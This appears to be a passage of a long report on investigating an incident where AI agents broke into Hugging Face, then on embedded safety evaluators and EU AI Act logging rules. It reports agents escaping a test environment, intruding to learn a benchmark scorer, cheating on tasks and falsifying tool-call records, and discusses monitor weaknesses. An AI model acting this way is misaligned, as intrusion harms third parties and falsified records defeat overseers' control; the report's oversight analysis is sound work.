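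The agents made no apparent attempt to alter their recorded reasoning, and some commented there on the tests as they ran them. This made the falsification easier to find. An auditor who received only the tool calls, for instance because the operator considered the reasoning confidential, would not have had that evidence.

The message board could also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since agents had by then gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. METR found only failed attempts to edit or delete messages and thinks significant changes are unlikely, but it couldn't rule them out, partly because it had no transcripts from the later break-in. If OpenAI had sent a checkpoint of the board to an outside witness on 13 July, the investigators could have tested whether anyone changed the earlier messages in the following week.

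The records also have a gap before the attack. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July and told METR that this had erased the earlier messages. But OpenAI states in its technical report that it preserved the compromised system's storage when taking the system offline on 5 July. Some of those messages may still exist, and a later investigator should ask for them.

### Where the two sides' records meet

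The best evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face comes from a comparison the companies made on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it about the files, so this match didn't depend on either company repeating what the other had said. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account.

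The table shows how far the published evidence supports other findings.

| Finding | OpenAI's side | Hugging Face's side |
|---|---|---|
| Activity peaked on 11 July | The agents sent the most messages that day | Its timeline has the most actions that day |
| The agents lost access on 13 July | Transcripts show agents finding that their credentials no longer worked | It cut off access that day |
| About 700 agents took part | Transcripts and messages | No comparable count |
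| Nearly all ran on an unreleased research model | Transcripts and OpenAI's statements | It didn't know the model when it announced the intrusion |
| Agents falsified some tool-call records | Transcripts | None |

Agreement between reports is weaker evidence when they share a source. Hugging Face's timeline relies on OpenAI's blog for its account of how the agents escaped their test environment. METR took some technical details of the intrusion from the two companies' timelines. A detail that appears in all three reports may therefore come from only one.

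The reports disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that they came to steal the test solutions. This was a reasonable inference from its records, since it found access to no customer content other than five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the answers, but thought the scorer would reject answers obtained that way.

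METR's explanation is more convincing because it fits what the agents wrote while planning the attack. But a model's written reasoning may not be the cause of its actions, and only OpenAI has the transcripts. If OpenAI had kept them private, the public would probably have heard only the simpler story of stolen answers.

The extent of the damage should be easier to check from both sides. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Investigators could check those numbers against Hugging Face's logs, and use OpenAI's transcripts to check Hugging Face's claim that the agents accessed only five customer datasets.

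They could also resolve a discrepancy over the credentials used to start the attack. METR writes that an agent found two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI puts the number at 14. METR may have counted only those it saw working, and Hugging Face's login records should show which ones the agents used.

A full audit would try to match each of the 17,600 actions to a transcript. Unmatched actions would point to missing transcripts or another intruder. METR couldn't do this because both of its main datasets came from OpenAI, and it hadn't seen OpenAI's technical report before publication. Matching would also be difficult because the transcripts gave only the start and end times of each run. METR had to estimate the times of individual actions, and had only 20 exact times from OpenAI to test its method against.

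### Who set the terms

OpenAI decided which dates were in scope, ran the searches that selected the transcripts, and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 passages word for word, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

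Some readers objected that an investigation on these terms shouldn't be called independent. They pointed out that METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident and that the most useful questions, such as how the behaviour had arisen, were out of scope.

METR had admitted part of this in the report. The investigators knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions on the questions they were allowed to investigate. They had also secured the right to describe the terms of their access and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the report. They state on the first page that it hadn't.

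The early drafts also seem to have given METR some influence. OpenAI provided the larger set of transcripts after METR wrote that the first set was incomplete. An operator has a reason to supply missing records when an investigator can publish a list of them.

The objection affects some findings more than others. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent 700 attackers or a message board that its staff had failed to act on, so those findings are credible even though the evidence came from OpenAI. The reassuring findings are weaker because METR had to take OpenAI's word that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July. It also had to take OpenAI's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though it saw no sign of redaction. The finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from people depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

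The public can't check that reading because the transcripts are still private. OpenAI could at least preserve the exact files and let METR publish their hash, so that a court or regulator could confirm the files are unchanged if it later obtains them.

### The access METR wants for finding causes

Just before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for much deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR asked companies to keep a systematic log of incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the most serious ones. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or review them in depth. Two months earlier, METR had documented 44 such incidents in a report on several companies.

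| Proposed access | What it could establish | What METR had in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts or test environments | What the agents did, and under what conditions | About 1,300 transcripts, many with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | How the company ran the agents and collected the records | Nine researchers |
| The ability to run every model involved | Whether the behaviour recurs, and what changes it | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
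| Automated searches of the training data | Whether similar behaviour occurred in training, and how often | None |
| Retraining without certain data | Whether that data caused the behaviour | None |

Running the models matters because a transcript records only what happened once. METR suspects that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. To test METR's explanation, an investigator could give the same model solvable and impossible tasks and compare how often it tried to cheat on each. The investigator could also give it a chance to do something worse, to see where it would stop.

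The training data could help explain where the behaviour came from. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model partly while agents had access to an unintended message board and the internet. If agents that cheated with the board's help received higher scores, training may have taught the model to look for such boards. Investigators could search the training records to find out how often this happened. Establishing that it caused the attack would require an ablation, which means training another copy of the model without those runs and testing whether it behaves differently. This would be expensive for a large model, and OpenAI might object that it would reveal too much about its methods.

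METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first so that people get the basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI were roughly that kind of narrower investigation. A longer one would still need the research model that drove about 95% of the agents. OpenAI shut the model down after the incident and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The shutdown was a sensible precaution because the model had just broken into another company, but it also prevented anyone from repeating the behaviour under controlled conditions. OpenAI kept encrypted copies in restricted storage, so it could still let investigators run the model in an isolated environment.

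## Embedded evaluators: who is let in and who decides what is published

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders read its transcripts for six days. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to host outside evaluators for longer and let them examine models during training, not only after an accident. The industry calls this embedded evaluation. It is voluntary, so each company negotiates who comes in, what they may read and what they may publish.

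### Why querying a model isn't enough

Most outside evaluators have tested models by giving them questions and tasks and studying the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an audit needs more than this. An auditor who can only send queries finds the failures those queries trigger, and learns little about their causes. With access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), an auditor can search systematically for inputs that make the model misbehave, study its internal activity, or retrain it slightly to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, source code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. To limit leaks, they suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises and under legal agreements.

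Queries are even less reliable when a model recognises tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns that such a model could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once deployed. Outsiders can also use training records to answer questions that they can't answer by querying the model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities: if a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, an outsider needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained it to pass.

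Another problem is that records of agents' actions also describe the people the agents work for. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) consider identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that investigators can read later. They warn that collecting this information centrally could threaten users' privacy and concentrate power in whoever holds it. They also discuss having companies that supply computing power or tools keep some of the records of agents that people run themselves. No single company would then hold all the records, but more companies would see private activity.

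Embedded evaluation avoids creating another central store of records, because the outsider goes to where they are already kept. But the company still holds them and can set conditions on who reads them.

### Short tests and approved reports

Evaluators have often had little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five business days before its release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard SecureBio helped write, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

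Evaluators haven't always controlled what they publish. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of a later test on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, although METR approved the final text.

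### The pilot review at OpenAI

OpenAI tried out deeper access from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

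The researchers found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this when they published their summary in October.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. METR had kept more control in the spring, when it assessed the risks from agents inside four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

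The evaluators said the pilot wasn't meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. That is reasonable for a security review, since a detailed public report could help an agent evade the monitors. But saying that OpenAI had removed something important wouldn't reveal a weakness, so security is a poor reason to stop evaluators from saying it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

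### Four agreements with different scopes

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms:

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Six people for four months |
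| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions of one model, with transcripts and monitoring records from its training and tests | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |

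METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its searches and experiments. It had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled what it will cover.

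After the first assessment, Transluce and OpenAI plan another of about eight weeks in early 2027, on how test results affect decisions to release a model. None of the four initial assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers that check an embedded evaluator's main job.

### What Apollo can read and publish

Apollo will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the rules and controls that its developers have put on it or its successors. It will assess four claims:

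1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will provide relevant code, datasets, and reinforcement learning results, including the rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo can also query versions of the model saved during training. This is much more access than only being able to query the finished model. For example, if a model hid a mistake during training and received a high reward for it, Apollo could see the reward and any available reasoning.

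Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but it has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo will find this promise hard to check because it can't judge a file it hasn't seen, and a damaging file about how OpenAI trains its models may well contain trade secrets too.

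OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo may suggest candidates. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI.

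Apollo will publish two reports setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is a clear improvement on the pilot review.

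The rules for conversations with employees are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines and the records fall outside the agreed period, Apollo must leave out the engineer's claim. It can still report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

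The rule has some merit because it keeps rumours out of the report and pushes evaluators to look for records. But when evaluators request attestation, OpenAI learns what somebody has said and, with a short list of authorised employees, may be able to guess who said it.

Employees have recent reasons to worry about this. Weeks before it announced the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies the researchers' allegations and says all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining employees may now be more cautious with evaluators.

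### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic promises broader access than OpenAI but has published fewer terms. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which will test models and their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says embedded evaluators will have "access comparable to an employee's". They are supposed to watch models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. They can also verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, which none of OpenAI's four initial assessments does.

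Anthropic says that many details are still unsettled, and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Apollo has published the limits on its access but Faculty has not, so outsiders can't tell which of them sees more.

The companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and they also describe the money differently. Anthropic says it will build capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it as an investment in AI safety, which would include a lot of work unrelated to outside evaluators.

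Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, will need Anthropic's approval to publish if Anthropic counts it as a new firm.

### Trade secrets and the right to publish

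The companies have good reasons to be careful. Someone with an employee's access to training code could take a valuable method to a competitor, and Accenture is free to work with other developers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Technology companies also routinely require contractors to keep such information confidential.

One of Reuters' sources described two precautions under discussion. Employees could watch evaluators work, and evaluators embedded at one laboratory could be barred from working at another at the same time. The second precaution seems sensible for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't embed staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and comparing the two laboratories would be harder. Constant observation of evaluators would also make it harder for employees to speak freely.

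Confidentiality is hardest to settle when a trade secret is also evidence of risk. For example, the way a company rewards its models during training may be commercially valuable and may also explain why its agents cheat. If the company redacts it, readers lose that explanation.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said the sources' description didn't fit all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text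 of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Apollo's November terms are consistent with OpenAI's answer, but the pilot review's terms weren't. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company that interprets "confidential" broadly could use such a contract to block publication, even without a formal right to approve reports.

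In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators ask for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because companies can otherwise almost dictate the terms. A narrower remedy would be to let another expert, bound by the same confidentiality, read the redacted passages and report publicly whether each redaction was justified.

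### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's tools to companies.

The evaluators' letter says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture doesn't appear to meet the first condition. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's payments depend on the findings, but a damaging report could hurt the joint business, which gives Accenture a similar incentive to report favorably. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict.

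METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic is discussing embedded work that METR would fund itself. Anthropic would then not be paying METR for the work, but METR acknowledges that free use of the companies' products and its work with unreleased models also encourage it to stay on good terms with them. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

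Goodfire's findings will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. Its work may be useful for safety, but it shouldn't count for much as public oversight.

### What the companies promised and what OpenAI signed

On 29 September, between the pledges and OpenAI's agreements, executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how to carry out the reviews.

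| | September pledges | White House accord | OpenAI's November terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Not specified | Selected resources within an agreed scope |
| Conversations with staff | Directly with employees, according to Anthropic | Not specified | For Apollo, employees OpenAI has authorised |
| Publication | Editorial independence | Not specified | For Apollo, its own conclusions, with redactions of confidential evidence |

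According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its agreements support its commitments under the accord. This is plausible, since the accord requires little. The agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised on 12 September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired researchers, accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's pledge.

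OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Employee-level access is an imprecise standard, because companies restrict what their own staff can see. But employees can usually ask a colleague about something odd or search old messages without first agreeing a new scope with the company. An evaluator who finds an unexpected problem outside the agreed period may have to negotiate before investigating it.

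### Reading a record and verifying it

Even with an employee's access, an evaluator would mostly read records that the company's own software wrote. Apollo's third claim is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo can support this claim only with evidence about every relevant use, as with the emails in Zhao's example.

OpenAI will share flagged behaviours with Apollo, but these include only what the monitors caught. Apollo would also need sessions the monitors didn't flag and a way to know how many sessions took place. If another company supplies the computers, its usage records could help Apollo look for missing sessions.

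METR faces a similar problem with its training run. Suppose that one transcript in a thousand contains a certain kind of misbehaviour, and METR reads 3,000 chosen at random. Its chance of including at least one example is:

```
1 - 0.999^3000 = about 95%
```

This holds only if METR draws its sample from the complete set. The 95% figure is meaningless if OpenAI chooses the 3,000 transcripts or if its software has lost the relevant ones.

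OpenAI could make the sampling easier to verify by building a Merkle tree over all the transcripts and giving METR the root before METR chooses any. Each transcript would then come with an inclusion proof, so OpenAI couldn't change it after learning that METR had picked it. But METR would still need separate evidence that the tree included every transcript.

Apollo also needs to know that the model it queries is the one OpenAI says it is. If an outside witness had received a hash of each saved version during training, Apollo could compare the matching hash with one computed from the files it was testing. Apollo would have to control or at least observe that computation, because a company that substituted another model could also report the expected hash.

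Verifying the repairs made after the pilot review would be simpler. METR and Redwood already know which weaknesses they found, so OpenAI could let them try the same attacks on the current system and publish whether any still worked.

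## The EU AI Act: who must keep an agent's logs and who may demand them

The embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic read what the companies have agreed to show them. The EU AI Act gives public authorities legal powers to obtain information about some AI systems without the company's agreement, and requires companies to keep logs that an authority may later want. Its scope article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

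### When an agent counts as high-risk

The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, an agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device or lift, or is itself such a product, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. An agent can also be high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring or policing.

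Being an agent doesn't affect whether a system falls under the Act's high-risk rules. The term "Agentic AI" has been in the Act since July 2026, but only in a list of codes that certification bodies use when they apply for approval. Operator's egg order would fall outside the high-risk rules because shopping isn't a listed use. An agent that edits code or emails a firm's documents would usually fall outside them too.

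Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use because they do only minor work. For example, an agent that only books interview times performs a "narrow procedural task". The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, so an agent that scores applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The provider is the first to assess whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons, register the system and show the assessment to any authority that asks. If it wrongly decides that its agent is exempt, there may be no log by the time an authority disagrees. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on classification, which should help providers avoid such errors.

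Many agents have no fixed purpose, so an employer might tell a general assistant to sort job applications. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes an agent this way takes on the provider's duties, including logging. The original provider must supply documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its agent is not to be changed into a high-risk system. If the terms of use include a sentence to that effect, the employer could have to keep logs without help from the company whose harness writes them.

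### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

None of the duties for high-risk AI systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
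| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), so authorities already have most of their investigative powers. But they can't yet penalise a company for failing to log a hiring agent's actions.

Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor launches a hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling that design without meeting the logging rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Agents change often, and a new underlying model could well count as a significant change. An authority would need a record of versions to find out when a vendor changed models, which an exempt vendor doesn't have to log.

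The rules for products may also end up weaker than the rest. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act. It may limit the articles on logging, retention and access to logs, among others. Machinery moves to separate rules, which must reflect the duties to enable and keep logs but need not reflect the article on authorities' access to them. An inspector investigating an agent that controls a factory robot would therefore probably have to rely on general powers under product law.

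### What a provider must log

Article 12 is short. In the European Commission's *Article 12*, the central sentence requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
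- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale
- helping the deployer monitor it in use

The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which inputs produced a match and who checked the result. For every other high-risk agent, the provider must work out the fields from the three purposes. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* sensibly suggests logging each use of the model with its inputs, tracking versions of the data, and giving each run a unique ID. The article doesn't mention tool calls, approvals or delegated authority, so a provider could argue that it is enough to log the name of each tool call without its arguments. But such a log would make it very hard to identify a risk of discrimination.

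*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that even full logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. A log might show that a recruiter accepted an agent's ranking but not whether the recruiter had opened any of the applications. The argument fits Article 12's purpose better than its wording, which leaves a lot to the provider's judgement.

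### Six months

Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws can change the period, especially data protection law, which discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so once the logs are deleted, an investigator may well be able to learn how an agent was supposed to work but not what it did.

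Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The Act doesn't define control, so it may be unclear who controls the logs when one company's software runs on another's computers. Vendors and customers can decide by contract who stores the log, and an authority that doesn't know about the contract may ask the wrong company first.

Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. Someone who loses a job opportunity in January may not learn until September that other applicants had the same experience, and by then the company may have lawfully deleted the log. Providers and deployers could keep hashes for longer, or clear personal details from old entries without breaking the chain, as aiAuthZ does, but the Act doesn't require either. Article 73 does protect some evidence after a serious incident, because the provider must inform the authorities before altering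 the system in a way that could affect a later investigation.

### Who may demand what

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules. Each EU country designates its own authorities, which also have the general powers EU law gives product inspectors. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms.

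| Who asks | What they can obtain | From whom | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | Automatically generated logs (Article 21) | Provider | A reasoned request, for logs under the provider's control |
| National authority | Documentation and the data used for training and testing (Article 74) | Provider | Only what the authority needs for its task |
| National authority | Source code (Article 74) | Provider | The code is necessary, and other checks have failed or proved insufficient |
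| AI Office | The same, plus copies taken during inspections (Article 75a) | Companies it supervises | A request or binding decision that states its purpose |
| European Commission | Documentation and other information about a general-purpose model (Article 91) | Model's provider | Necessary for assessing whether the provider complies |
| European Commission | Access to the model, including its source code (Article 92) | Model's provider | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |

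Article 21 names only providers, so it doesn't help an authority when the evidence is on a deployer's servers. The authority can instead use its general powers under the product-inspection law, which lets inspectors require documents and data relevant to compliance. *Article 74* (European Commission) extends that law to everyone the Act covers, including deployers.

Access to source code is much harder to get than access to logs. An authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and that tests and audits based on the provider's documents and data were exhausted or weren't enough. Examining logs before code seems right for most questions about an agent's conduct, because the code shows only what the harness could record, not what it did record. But an investigator who suspects that the harness omits certain actions would want to see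 the code early.

The AI Office has the strongest powers. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can order a company to retain any data needed to assess compliance, which would prevent the company from deleting that data after six months if the order came in time. It can fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers to its binding requests, and can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It may also appoint independent experts and auditors to assist it, which would let an organisation like METR examine an agent's records under a public mandate without first negotiating terms with the company.

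The Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92 concern models, not agents. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, it could plausibly request transcripts to check whether a developer had managed its model's risks. Such a request would be harder to justify for the research model behind most of that attack, which OpenAI had never released. Neither article requires developers to keep transcripts. The Commission must also consult the EU's AI Board before evaluating a model under Article 92.

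Article 78 requires all these authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect trade secrets and source code, and delete the data once they no longer need it. Deletion protects job applicants as well as companies, but it may also remove the only copy outside the company. An authority could still keep the log's hash for later comparison.

### What affected people and researchers can get

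A rejected job applicant can ask for an explanation of the decision but not for the log. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III can obtain from the deployer a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was not itself postponed, but the article defining high-risk systems was, so people probably can't use the right until December 2027. Data protection law also lets them request a copy of their personal data, which may include parts of a log.

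They can also complain to a national authority. Article 85 gives this right to anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act, which would include a researcher or a rival company, although EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* describes it as a right of affected people. A complaint may lead an authority to read the log, but it doesn't entitle the person who complained to see it.

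Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can obtain information kept under the Act, in a machine-readable format, if they need it for their work. Since the Omnibus, they must make the request through the market surveillance authority, which must then get the material from the company if necessary. This saves companies from answering several bodies at once, but it adds a step during which a log can expire.

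The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to logs, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission and can ask it to obtain information about general-purpose models, but only for the Commission's purposes. The public can see only a database of registered high-risk systems and the main content of the AI Office's formal decisions, so nobody outside government can check an agent's logs in the way that exposed Fina's certificates.

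### A hiring agent with parts from three companies

Suppose that a retailer uses an agent to help choose a store manager. A software vendor built the agent on another company's model and runs it on the vendor's own servers. The agent reads 400 applications, looks up candidates' work history online, scores everyone and emails 12 invitations. A rejected candidate of 58 suspects that it marked down older people. (The case is invented, and takes place after December 2027.)

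The agent is high-risk because National Law Review and the Act itself place AI used in employment under Annex III. The three companies have different records and different duties:

| Company | Role under the Act | Records it probably holds | Duty to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Prompts and replies; the model version that answered | No duty to log the agent's use of the model |
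| Vendor | Provider of the high-risk agent | The harness's log, with tool calls and scores; technical documentation | Six months or more for the log, ten years for the documentation |
| Retailer | Deployer | Applications, recruiters' decisions, sent emails | Six months or more for any of the agent's logs it controls |

The candidate asks the retailer for an explanation and complains to the national authority. The authority requests the vendor's log and documentation, and uses its general powers to get the retailer's applications and emails. It can then compare the two companies' records. If the retailer received 400 applications and the vendor's log has scores for only 391, someone has to account for the other nine. The second set of records exists because the work is divided between companies; the Act doesn't require it.

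The authority might be unable to see the full record for several reasons. If the retailer had installed the agent on its own computers, the vendor might control no logs, and the retailer might have left the logging at its default settings. The agent might also have passed the work-history search to another company's agent. If that agent doesn't count as high-risk, nobody had to log what it read.

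The model company is the weakest link because it can delete its copies of the records under its own policy. Those copies would be the best available check on the vendor's log, since Dai and colleagues found that a model provider's copies matched their independent ledger exactly. To test whether age affected the score, the authority would also want to submit the same application with a different birth date to the same version of the model, which the company may have retired.

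The Act offers two partial remedies. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the model company to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. A careful vendor would use the agreement to secure copies of the model's replies and advance notice of model retirements. Under Article 75, if the authority still can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever it considers relevant, but it can't supply replies that the model company has already deleted.

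If the model company had also built the agent, the AI Office would supervise the company as the provider, and the national authority would remain responsible for the retailer. Each authority would have half of the evidence, so they would have to share it to make the comparison above.

### Tamper evidence and the missing standards

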